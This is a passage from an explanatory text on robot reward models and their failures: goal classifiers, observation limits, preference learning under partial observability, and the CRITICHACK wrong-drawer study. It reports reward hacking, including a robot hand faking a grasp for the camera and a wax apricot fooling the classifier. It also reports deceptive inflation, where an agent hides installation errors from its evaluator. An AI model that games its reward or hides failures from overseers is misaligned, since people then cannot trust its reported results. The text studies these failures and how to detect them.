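The case in the third row does little harm, because the low score pushes the agent toward the other nine success states, and the scores even out once its visits match the examples. The case in the fourth row is worse, because the ideal classifier can't distinguish a success that nobody photographed from a mistake. For example, a robot that puts a book in an unphotographed slot would learn to avoid that slot.

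A real classifier may treat similar states alike. If it doesn't distinguish between the ten success states, they count as one state with a q of 1, and their score can't fall below 0.5. This may also keep the score of a false positive from falling if it resembles a success. A classifier that picks up irrelevant differences can instead score real successes too low. If the user took every photograph in daylight and the robot works at night, the classifier can tell the user's images from the robot's by brightness and give even the robot's real successes a score near 0. A classifier may also rely on the wrong object in the picture.

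The formula doesn't determine the score of a state that appears in neither set, because q and v are both 0. VICE therefore corrects a false positive only after the agent finds it. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with ring attacks, and Gupta and Joshi report something similar for language-model judges. Researchers fine-tuned judges on the words and symbols that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two data sets. But a new search found other words and symbols that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

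### How well VICE works

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, trained once to distinguish success examples from the states that a random policy visits. They also tested an agent that received the true signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, so smaller numbers are better. These results use the rule that rewards the agent for meeting the goal at every step.

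| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, seen in images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" walking to a spot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object, seen in images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely makes progress because it starts 3 metres from its goal. VICE outperforms even the true signal on the ant and pushing tasks, because its scores guide the agent before the agent first reaches the goal. In the maze, the difference between VICE and the fixed classifier is small compared with the variation between runs.

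Singh and colleagues tested their version of VICE on a real robot arm, with 80 success examples per task and ten test trials. With the fixed classifier, the robot failed every trial. With VICE, it draped the cloth every time and shelved the book in 60 per cent of trials, but never pushed the mug onto its coaster. They explain that VICE usually needs many success examples, sometimes thousands, to prevent overfitting. When people supplied a few dozen more labels during training, the robot succeeded in every trial of all three tasks.

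### Keeping unfamiliar states in play

A classifier can also become so good at rejecting the agent's states that it scores every visited state near 0, which leaves the agent with no information about which way to go. Common methods of smoothing the scores can make this worse. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows a maze in which VICE rewards the agent for straight-line closeness to the goal, so the agent gets stuck instead of taking the longer route around.

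MURAL makes the classifier's output less certain for states that are rare in its training data. In principle, it scores a state by training two classifiers on the data plus that state, which is labelled 1 (success) for the first and 0 (failure) for the second. If the first classifier gives the state's success label a probability of p₁, and the second gives its failure label a probability of p₀, the score is p₁/(p₁ + p₀). Far from all the data, either label is easy to fit, so both probabilities are high and the score is close to 0.5. Among many visited states, the success label is hard to fit, so the score is low.

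The result is exact if the classifier stores a separate number for every state. Suppose a state occurs G times among the success examples and N times among the visited states. Adding one success makes p₁ equal to (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one failure makes p₀ equal to (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The score is then

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

A state that appears in neither set scores 0.5. After eight visits without a matching success example, it scores 0.1. The method therefore rewards the agent for trying new states and gradually reduces the reward for revisiting those that match no success example.

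Successful states don't always keep a score of 0.5 here either. With ten matching examples, a success state scores 0.92 before the first visit, 0.5 after ten visits and 0.1 after 98. Once visits outnumber the matching examples, the state scores lower than one the agent has never seen, so the agent has a reason to leave. Li and colleagues train on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. This limits the effect, but some of it remains if the agent concentrates on one of many success states.

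Training two classifiers for every score would take far too long, so MURAL uses *meta-learning*, which prepares a network so that a single small adjustment approximates full retraining. Li and colleagues report that this is several orders of magnitude faster. Without the preparation, a single adjustment gave much worse results.

In tests on seven simulated tasks, including two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a walking ant and a robotic hand, MURAL learned faster than VICE and often ended with better performance. It also did about as well as, or better than, a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. In one test it had covered only about 70 per cent of the possible states when it settled on a solution, so it was not simply exploring everywhere. The agent did poorly when MURAL's classifier was used only to reward novelty and an ordinary classifier handled the success examples.

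These tests are easier than a real kitchen. In most of them the classifier received the full state, and in the hand test it received the object's position, so it never had to work from camera images. Trying unfamiliar states is harmless in simulation, while a real robot might have to break a plate to learn that broken plates are bad. If a false positive looks identical to a success to the classifier, neither MURAL nor VICE can lower its score without also lowering the score of the success.

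## Why sensor readings do not settle what happened

A good wax apricot can look exactly like a real one in a photograph. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, uses an apricot example to distinguish what people want from what an agent's training rewards. In the example, people want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video image of the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate.

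The environmental goal is met when an apricot is on the plate, even if nobody is looking, while the goal about readings is met whenever the signal arrives. An agent pursuing either goal does the same thing as long as a real apricot is the only way to trigger the signal. The article lists four ways the agent could get the signal without putting an apricot on the plate. It could make a fake that fools the person, take over the button, change how a press of the button reaches it, or take control of the reward channel. A goal classifier that scores the camera image removes the person and the button, but the agent could still hold a picture of an apricot in front of the lens.

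### Identical observations get identical rewards

Write O(s) for the observation that the sensors produce in state s, and r for a reward model that scores observations. Let s₁ be the state with a real apricot and s₂ the state with a wax one, and suppose both produce the same image o. Then

r(O(s₁)) = r(o) = r(O(s₂))

The environmental goal is met in s₁ and not in s₂, so no function r of the image can match it, however large the network and however many labels it learned from. Suppose labellers pick up the fruit each time and find that 7 in 10 of these images came from real apricots. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model outputs 0.7 for all of them, and a million more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

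The argument applies only if the images are identical, or differ at random in the same way for both fruits. Real wax may reflect light slightly differently, and then a better network might find the difference. So when a score is wrong, it matters where the information went missing:

| What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads an adequate image | A peach is plainly visible, and the model scores it as an apricot | More labels or a better model |
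| The image is inadequate for any model | The wax apricot looks identical to a real one | Another sensor, or knowledge of what happened earlier |
| The image misleads the labeller | A seam in the wax is visible, but the labeller overlooks it | A clearer view, more time, or allowance for what the labeller believed |

Testing the model on new labelled images can reveal the misread peach, because the model's output differs from the label. It can't reveal the overlooked seam if the people labelling the test images overlook it too, just as a test against expert backgammon moves would have counted slotting as correct. It also can't reveal the identical wax apricot if people label from the photograph, because finding that error requires somebody to check the plate.

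DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, an account of the project by Christiano and colleagues, describes a case like the misread peach. If people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model estimated rewards for situations nobody had judged, sometimes too high. One agent learned to keep hitting a ball back and forth instead of winning or losing the point. Anyone watching the screen could see that nobody was scoring, so further labels could have corrected the reward model.

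### How correct labels go out of date

Suppose people collect 1,000 photographs that appear to show an apricot on the plate, and check the plate each time. They find an apricot in 990 cases and something else, perhaps a small peach, in the other 10. They label each photograph by what they found, so every label is correct. Such a photograph is a 99 per cent reliable sign of success, and a classifier that scores these photographs at 0.99 is perfectly calibrated.

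But the 99 per cent depends on what the agent was doing when people took the photographs. Suppose an honest attempt produces a good-looking photograph 60 per cent of the time, because apricots roll off the plate. A wax apricot with a flat base produces one 95 per cent of the time. The classifier scores both kinds of photograph alike, so training shifts the agent towards wax:

| Attempts that use wax | Photographs that look good | Plates with a real apricot | Good-looking photographs that are genuine |
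|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 59.4% | 99% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 84% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 29.7% | 38% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The agent's success rate, as measured by the classifier, has risen from 60 to 95 per cent even though the agent has stopped doing the task. Every original label is still correct. The agent changed what ordinary photographs indicate about whether the task was done, so it didn't have to search for a rare one that the classifier misjudged.

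New labels help less than one might expect because, as with VICE, lowering the score for wax apricots also lowers it for real ones. The agent then has no reason to go back to real apricots. If it did, new labels would raise the score for both, and the agent would be rewarded for wax again. People could base the reward on their own check of the plate instead of the photograph. This works as long as they can check every plate and can tell wax from real apricots by handling them.

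### A hand in front of the object

Christiano and colleagues' project produced an apparent success of this kind. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's own account of the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. Instead, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, that the people saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The robot never learned the fine movements needed to handle an object.

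The robot could have learned to line its hand up with the object without detecting that anyone was watching. Its first movements were random, and some presumably produced that alignment in clips that people then preferred.

The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem, but gives no figures for how often the hand fooled people before or after. The fix suggests that the evaluators were not simply careless, since they could make the same kind of judgement once the picture had better depth cues. However, it addressed only one trick, which somebody had already noticed.

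### When people see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of what an agent learns from people in this position. In their model the agent sees the full state and the labeller sees only observations. Write s for the whole sequence of states in an attempt, o for the sequence of observations that the labeller receives, and G(s) for the attempt's true total reward. On seeing o, the labeller forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind it. She values the attempt at the average total under that belief:

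V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

She then chooses between two attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using V in place of the true totals, G. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic picture of human judgement. Ordinary preference learning ignores the difference between V and G. If a given state always produces the same observation, preference learning with unlimited comparisons learns V, and the agent maximises how good its attempts look.

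On any one attempt the labeller may overestimate or underestimate the true total. Averaged over all the attempts a policy makes, this gives

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose no policy has both the highest true value and the highest apparent value. Compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The other two terms must make up the difference, so the main theorem is that the best-looking policy increases overestimation, reduces underestimation, or does both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation that makes the policy look better *deceptive inflation*. They call a reduction in underestimation that costs true reward *overjustification*, as when a student spends a whole meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

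The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not show how large the loss will be. The two worked cases are more informative. In both, an agent installs software and a person judges the agent by reading a log of messages.

In the first case the agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, and it can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, and that the installation works half the time. If the person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such a log hides a failure, they will value it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

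| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent learns to hide errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. It would show them only if the person thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83 per cent.

In the second case, the agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long, detailed log, which the person would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 6 with the ordinary log and 5 with the long one, failure is worth −5, skipping the installation is worth 0, and the installation works nine times in ten. The ordinary log is best, with a true value of 4.9. But if the person believes that a blank log means success only 10 per cent of the time, the ordinary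 log looks worth 0.04 and the long log 4, so the agent writes long logs, which is called overjustification.

If she believes it 90 per cent of the time, a blank log looks worth 5.4. The agent can guarantee a blank log by installing nothing, so it skips the task. Whatever her level of trust, the agent never installs NumPy with the ordinary log, because skipping the task leaves the same blank log without the risk of an error message.

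Lang and colleagues tested both cases with a simulated labeller. In the CUDA case, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy case, the results matched the prediction in all but four settings. This confirms the calculations but does not show how real people read logs.

### Allowing for what the labeller believed

If developers knew the labeller's beliefs, they could look for a reward function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that her choices still wouldn't reveal a change to the true reward totals if, for every sequence of observations, the change averages to zero under her belief. In the CUDA case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Her choices therefore determine only the average reward across the two possibilities under her belief, and a reward function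 that gives an enormous reward for success with suppression can fit them perfectly. In the NumPy case, her choices leave no such ambiguity.

In four test settings, ordinary preference learning never led to the best action, while the version that accounted for the labeller's beliefs did in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory left the reward function ambiguous in that setting. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward totals. The method is hard to apply in practice because people don't hold probabilities over complete sequences of states, and nobody could write them all down.

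*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs in terms of a few features that the person cares about. If developers know that a person believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

In one example, a reviewer sees every line of some computer code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she has seen a vulnerability, nobody can tell from her ratings how much she dislikes them, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits all four ratings. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that she does notice, makes it possible to determine how much she dislikes them, even though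 she still overlooks the earlier one.

Lang and Forré prove that, in general, her feedback is enough if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of the feature lists she believed she saw. Applying this result still requires someone to know what she believed. They propose using large AI models to build an approximate model of her beliefs, but don't test the idea.

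Limited attention makes this harder, because a labeller may hesitate either when two options are close in value or when they pay little attention to the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, multiplies the true difference between two options by a number for how much attention the labeller gives to it. If the labeller has no habitual preference, such as for the first option shown, a difference of 0.5 with an attention of 1 gives the better option a 62 per cent chance of being chosen. A difference of 5 with an attention of 0.1 gives the same chance. A serious but well-hidden flaw can therefore look like a trivial one, and collecting more labels only measures the 62 per cent more accurately. Even finding out which option is better takes about 100 times as many labels when attention falls to a tenth.

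### More cameras, touch and memory

Better sensors address the problem more directly, and they help. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested a reward model on 180 real robot attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desktop. The model judged the outcome correctly 83.9 per cent of the time from one camera view and 92.8 per cent from several, so the extra views removed more than half of the errors. Single-view models tend to lose track of an object when something blocks the camera. In the 2017 example, a second view would probably have shown that the hand was in front of the object.

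*AnyviewMeter* (2026) found a smaller gain in a test that averaged one model's scores from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. A measure of how well the scores ranked moments by progress rose from about 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

Touch supplies information that a camera may lack, such as the forces between finger and object. In *The Feeling of Success*, Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017) collected more than 9,000 grasping trials with touch sensors on both fingers of a gripper, and found that adding touch to vision substantially improved grasping. But a model may not make good use of the extra readings. *Integrating High-Resolution Tactile Sensing into Grasp Stability Prediction* (2022) examined a network that often failed when the gripper partly blocked the view, even though it received touch readings as well as images and depth. The paper attributes this to the network's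 heavy reliance on vision.

Sensor readings can also differ between success and failure by too little to be useful in practice. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines which sensors could reveal the failures among simulated attempts that a robot had flagged as successful. Readings from the robot's own joints did differ, but only by about one part in a thousand in velocity, which is detectable in a noiseless simulator but would be too small for a real robot's sensors to pick up.

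Another option is to score the whole history of readings instead of the latest image. If the camera recorded the agent taking a wax apricot out of a drawer, the final image no longer has to settle what is on the plate. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a system that uses the history to compute a probability b(s) for each possible state, and then scores an action a by the average reward:

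r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

Suppose a real apricot scores 1 and a wax one scores 0. If the history makes it 90 per cent probable that the apricot is wax, the score is 0.1. A model that receives only the final image has to give both fruits the same score, because they look identical in it.

But the probabilities come from a learned world model, and its errors carry over into the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci distinguish the error caused by too few human comparisons from the error caused by a faulty world model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first. Their guarantee that the second error stays under control also requires any two states to have some chance of leading to the same next state. If the agent does nothing, a wax apricot stays wax and a real one stays real, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work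 well without it.

The identical-observation argument still applies after all of these additions, even if o stands for everything that every sensor has ever recorded. A world in which somebody swapped the apricot for a wax one before it reached the kitchen may produce the same complete record as a world in which nobody did. The agent can also influence the record, for example by putting a television screen in front of a camera.

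Even an agent that shares people's goals may sometimes do best by reducing what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves this for cases such as when the agent has private information and no more direct way to communicate it. The paper also shows that a person who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities, although she becomes less certain. In the apricot example, someone who knew that half of the attempts used wax would correctly give a good-looking photograph a 38 per cent chance of being genuine. The classifier went wrong because it kept assuming the old policy.

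Extra sensors help mainly by making staging harder. If fooling three cameras, a set of scales and a touch sensor takes more effort than fetching an apricot, an agent that maximises its score has no reason to try. A test problem on Arbital shows how this protection could fail. During training, limits on the agent's actions ensure that only real apricots produce a reward. When those limits later widen, the agent gains an easier way to get the reward. A second signal that detects tampering with the first would help only until the agent could interfere with that signal too. Sensors that are adequate for one agent may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one, even if the task and the labels stay the same.

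## Reward models for robots trained on labelled images and video

When a robot arm pushes a memory module into its slot on a circuit board, two small cameras on the wrist show nearly everything that matters. Goal classifiers work very well on jobs like this, but every job needs its own labelled images. Several reward models now avoid that work by scoring video of any robot against any instruction. However, a robot trained with one of these models can become more prone to a particular mistake even as it improves at its task.

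### One classifier for each task

Luo and colleagues tested SERL on two tasks in which a classifier supplied the reward: pressing a cable into a clip, and moving an object from one bin to another and back. Starting from 20 demonstrations of each task, the robot learned the cable task in 31 minutes and the bin task in 105, then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each. A robot that only imitated an expert, using 100 demonstrations, succeeded about a fifth as often on the cable task. SERL also succeeded in all 100 trials of inserting a component into a circuit board, but a hand-written rule supplied the reward there, so that result is not evidence about classifiers.

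*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) describes a newer system that does four assembly jobs, including seating a memory module and fitting a busbar, a part that carries electrical power. To collect labels, an operator first steers the robot through short runs and holds down a button whenever the part is properly in place. The software labels the frames recorded with the button down as successes and the rest as negatives, which gives about 1,500 successes and 3,000 negatives for each task. Each task has its own classifier, which receives only the wrist-camera views relevant to that task and stays fixed once the robot starts learning.

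The operator deliberately records near misses, such as a module that is half inserted, crooked or touching the wrong slot. A robot often reaches these states while learning, and they look a lot like success. Johannsmeier and Narang say these examples made the reward considerably more reliable, but they don't report a comparison with a reward trained without the near misses.

The reward is 1 if the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This cut-off limits the damage from extreme scores. If the reward is the logarithm of the output, as in SERL, the robot earns more for a false positive at 0.99 than for a real success at 0.9. With the cut-off, both earn 1. However, the reward no longer rises as the robot gets closer to the goal, which makes the demonstrations more important.

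In 100 test runs per task, the robot succeeded every time with a simple peg and 99 times each with the busbar and a testing fixture. With the memory module, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time, averaged over five training runs. An earlier system that built its classifier the same way succeeded 88 per cent of the time with the module and 85 per cent with the busbar. Most of the improvement came from better control of the arm's movements, so a good classifier isn't enough by itself.

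Singh and colleagues' robot, by contrast, failed every trial with a fixed classifier, but that classifier had only 80 success examples per task to learn from. The assembly robot also has much less freedom than a kitchen robot would, so it has few opportunities to reach a state that its classifier would wrongly label a success. The part is in the gripper from the start, each attempt begins within a few centimetres of the same place and lasts at most 20 seconds, and the operator takes over whenever the arm loses its alignment or becomes unsafe.

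### One model for every task

A general-purpose reward model usually starts as a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images and text together. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots. The model takes frames from a video and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs a score without anyone having to label images of the new task.

RoboReward and Robometer, both from 2026, are two such models. RoboReward rates an attempt from 1 to 5. It assigns a probability to each of the five ratings, and researchers can use the weighted average as a reward. If it gives 60 per cent to a 5 and 40 per cent to a 4, the average is 4.6, which is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robometer's developers trained it using comparisons between recorded attempts. For each frame, it estimates progress and the probability that the task is done.

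Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, show how to produce more than a million labels for such a model without human labellers. In a simulator, a program computes progress from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal. In real videos of experts, progress is estimated from the order of the frames, so in a video of 101 frames, frame 51 gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. To get examples of things going wrong, they play parts of the videos backwards, so that the progress labels fall, and make the simulated robot depart at random from the expert's movements. Their model learned from 41,000 videos labelled in this way, along with more general material on space and time. At each moment it writes out what has changed and then gives a progress score.

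Schroeder and colleagues tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real table. The robots began with random movements, and their only reward was the model's progress score. Using progress scores directly as rewards kept the agent in the corridor example from ever finishing, but here it was enough for the robots to succeed at least half the time on 24 tasks. When the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini gave the rewards, the robots reached that level on 7 and 5 tasks respectively. With Robometer and RoboReward, they had almost no success outside one of the simulators. Because Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 and chose the test, and learning from random movements is unusually hard, the ranking is less informative than how the models failed.

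For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compare the highest progress score that the model gave during an attempt with the highest true reward, both averaged over attempts. If the model's score is high and the true reward is low, the robot has learned to exploit the model's errors. If both are low, the model correctly gave the failing robot low scores, but they were too flat or noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly through exploitation, and SOLE-R1 mostly through a weak signal. A weak signal wastes developers' time, but they can see from the low scores that something is wrong. They can't see this when the robot exploits the model, because the scores are the same as for success.

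The training data seem to affect which failure occurs. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and some simple reversals, exploitation became much more common, because states that only looked close to the goal got inflated scores. This supports including near misses in the assembly robot's training data. When they removed the written reasoning instead, the scores became flatter and more of the failures came from a weak signal.

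They also found that all the models repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave moderate scores to scenes that looked like progress, such as a gripper lined up with an object it had not grasped. Extra cameras might help with the partly hidden objects, but the models misjudged the lined-up gripper even though the image was adequate.

### Opening the right drawer and the wrong one

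Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, looked for a mistake that developers would miss even if they measured true success. (This Luo is not the one behind SERL.) In their simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already slightly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator records the drawers' positions, while the reward model receives only eight video frames and the instruction.

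The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Luo, Xu and colleagues then trained it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run. One reward, included for comparison, was based on whether the middle drawer had actually opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and its last column also counts attempts in which the robot opened both drawers.

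| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All openings of the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3 to 5 points, but all five Robometer runs show the pattern. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 17 to 27 per cent and conclude that the reward model was working.

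The mistake carried over to a real robot arm. The policies ran without further training on a physical copy of the cabinet, for 120 trials per reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2 per cent, and those trained on the true opening in 10.0 per cent. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Success rose with both rewards, to 17.5 per cent for Robometer and 20.0 per cent for the true opening.

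Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. If one success and one failure are drawn at random from the starting policy's attempts, the chance that Robometer gives the success the higher score is 0.850. If the failure is always a wrong-drawer one, the chance is 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Most of the other 352 got nowhere, and for those the chance is 0.914. The overall figure is just the weighted average:

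(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Luo, Xu and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to find out what affected Robometer's scores. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell below 0.02, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and attempts that had opened the top drawer, which were now correct, averaged 0.60. Naming a different drawer had almost no effect on the scores, and RoboReward had the same weakness.

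Robometer's developers recommend a more elaborate reward, but it made no difference to the problem. The reward for each step is the estimated progress minus 1, until the probability of success passes 0.6. The attempt then ends, and the reward for that last step is the estimated progress, which is at most 1. No earlier step has a reward above 0, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth near the goal as the corridor agent did, but it does gain by reaching 0.6 quickly. In stored attempts from a related experiment, 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures passed 0.6, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with 73 per cent of successes, on average at step 295. Training on this reward raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points and success by only 5.7.

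### Why the mistake grows

It is tempting to conclude that training favours the wrong drawer because Robometer prefers it. Yet in the starting policy's attempts, successes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.64 against 0.61. Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the growth with a formula for how training shifts a policy. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The best policy then gives each possible attempt a probability of

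new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. A small β puts only a weak penalty on moving away from the old policy, so optimisation is stronger.

Take a policy like the starting one, with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong-drawer failures and 69 per cent other failures, and invent scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2 for them. With β at 0.5, the three products are

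0.17 × e^1.6 = 0.842

0.14 × e^1.5 = 0.627

0.69 × e^0.4 = 1.029

Dividing by their total of about 2.5 gives the second row of this table, and smaller values of β give the others:

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| β = 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| β = 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At first, both successes and wrong-drawer failures become more common, while other failures become less common. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.38 here. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it outscores the usual failure, in which the robot achieves nothing.

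In this example, wrong-drawer failures disappear again under strong enough optimisation, because every success scores higher than every such failure. Real scores overlap, however. With a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts collected during the study opened the wrong drawer. If wrong-drawer attempts get the highest scores, strong optimisation turns successes into failures. This happened in a restricted version of the task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that determined its movements. In one run of that version, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

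The formula predicts the size of the changes only roughly. Luo, Xu and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 test attempts to match the gain in score that Robometer training achieved. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over eight runs, they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often the policy does things it already did, but training also produces new behaviour.

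### Predicting the mistake before training

A second task was a harder test of the rule. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it would otherwise usually have stacked the correct cube rather than failed aimlessly. Applying the rule therefore means comparing the scores of a decoy stack and a correct stack.

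Luo, Xu and colleagues found that Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, almost regardless of which red cube stood there. They therefore predicted, before training, that decoy stacks would spread if the near-red decoy stood in the favoured position, but not if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no spread if the decoy stood in the favoured position but was sometimes blue. Robometer distinguishes blue from red, and the policy chooses the same position for both colours, so the correct cube's position would score higher on average.

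| Placement | Predicted | Decoy stacks before | After Robometer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy in the other position | no increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the favoured position | no increase | 18% | 0% |

In the two placements without an increase, Robometer training raised the success rate to 88 and 84 per cent. A developer who had tested only one of those placements would have had good reason to trust the model, but swapping two cubes would have ruined the result.

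Developers can use the rule as a check. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. Luo, Xu and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. In seven of the studies, they made the prediction before training.

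Comparing a reward model's average scores across types of failure can reveal a mistake only if somebody has thought to treat it as a separate type. For example, if nobody has separated out the failures in which the robot acts on the wrong object, their scores stay mixed in with those of other failures. The check also can't detect a mistake that the starting policy never makes, because there are no scores to average.

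### Hiding the wrong object from the reward model

Luo, Xu and colleagues propose removing the cause of the high score. After each simulated attempt, a program resets every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video frames again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show the arm in the same place but the upper drawer still closed. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

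Training on the new scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. Training on the true drawer opening had about the same effect. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

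A simpler rule gives no reward if any unnamed object moves more than a millimetre. The robot nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule gave almost none of them a reward. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides damage to anything else from Robometer. A robot that wrenched the upper drawer off its rails while opening the middle one would lose no reward, because the program puts the upper drawer back before Robometer receives the frames. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about objectives that leave out some attributes, and here the developers leave some out deliberately.

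A small classifier trained for this one task also solved the problem. It learned from 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, many of them made by policies from earlier training runs, so its training data probably included the mistake. Training the second policy with the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and slightly reduced wrong-drawer failures, while training it with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points. Robometer is a general model meant to make task-specific labels unnecessary, but multiplying its score by the classifier's gave no measurable improvement over the classifier alone.

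### Do pretrained models already judge as people do?

In Hibbard's design, the world model might learn to tell a person from a mannequin even though the recogniser that issues the reward cannot. A possible solution is to use a large pretrained model as the recogniser, since a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about what people like and dislike. If someone describes a robot that cleared the table by throwing the plates out of the window, a good chatbot will reply that the owner wouldn't want that, without needing labelled examples of broken plates.

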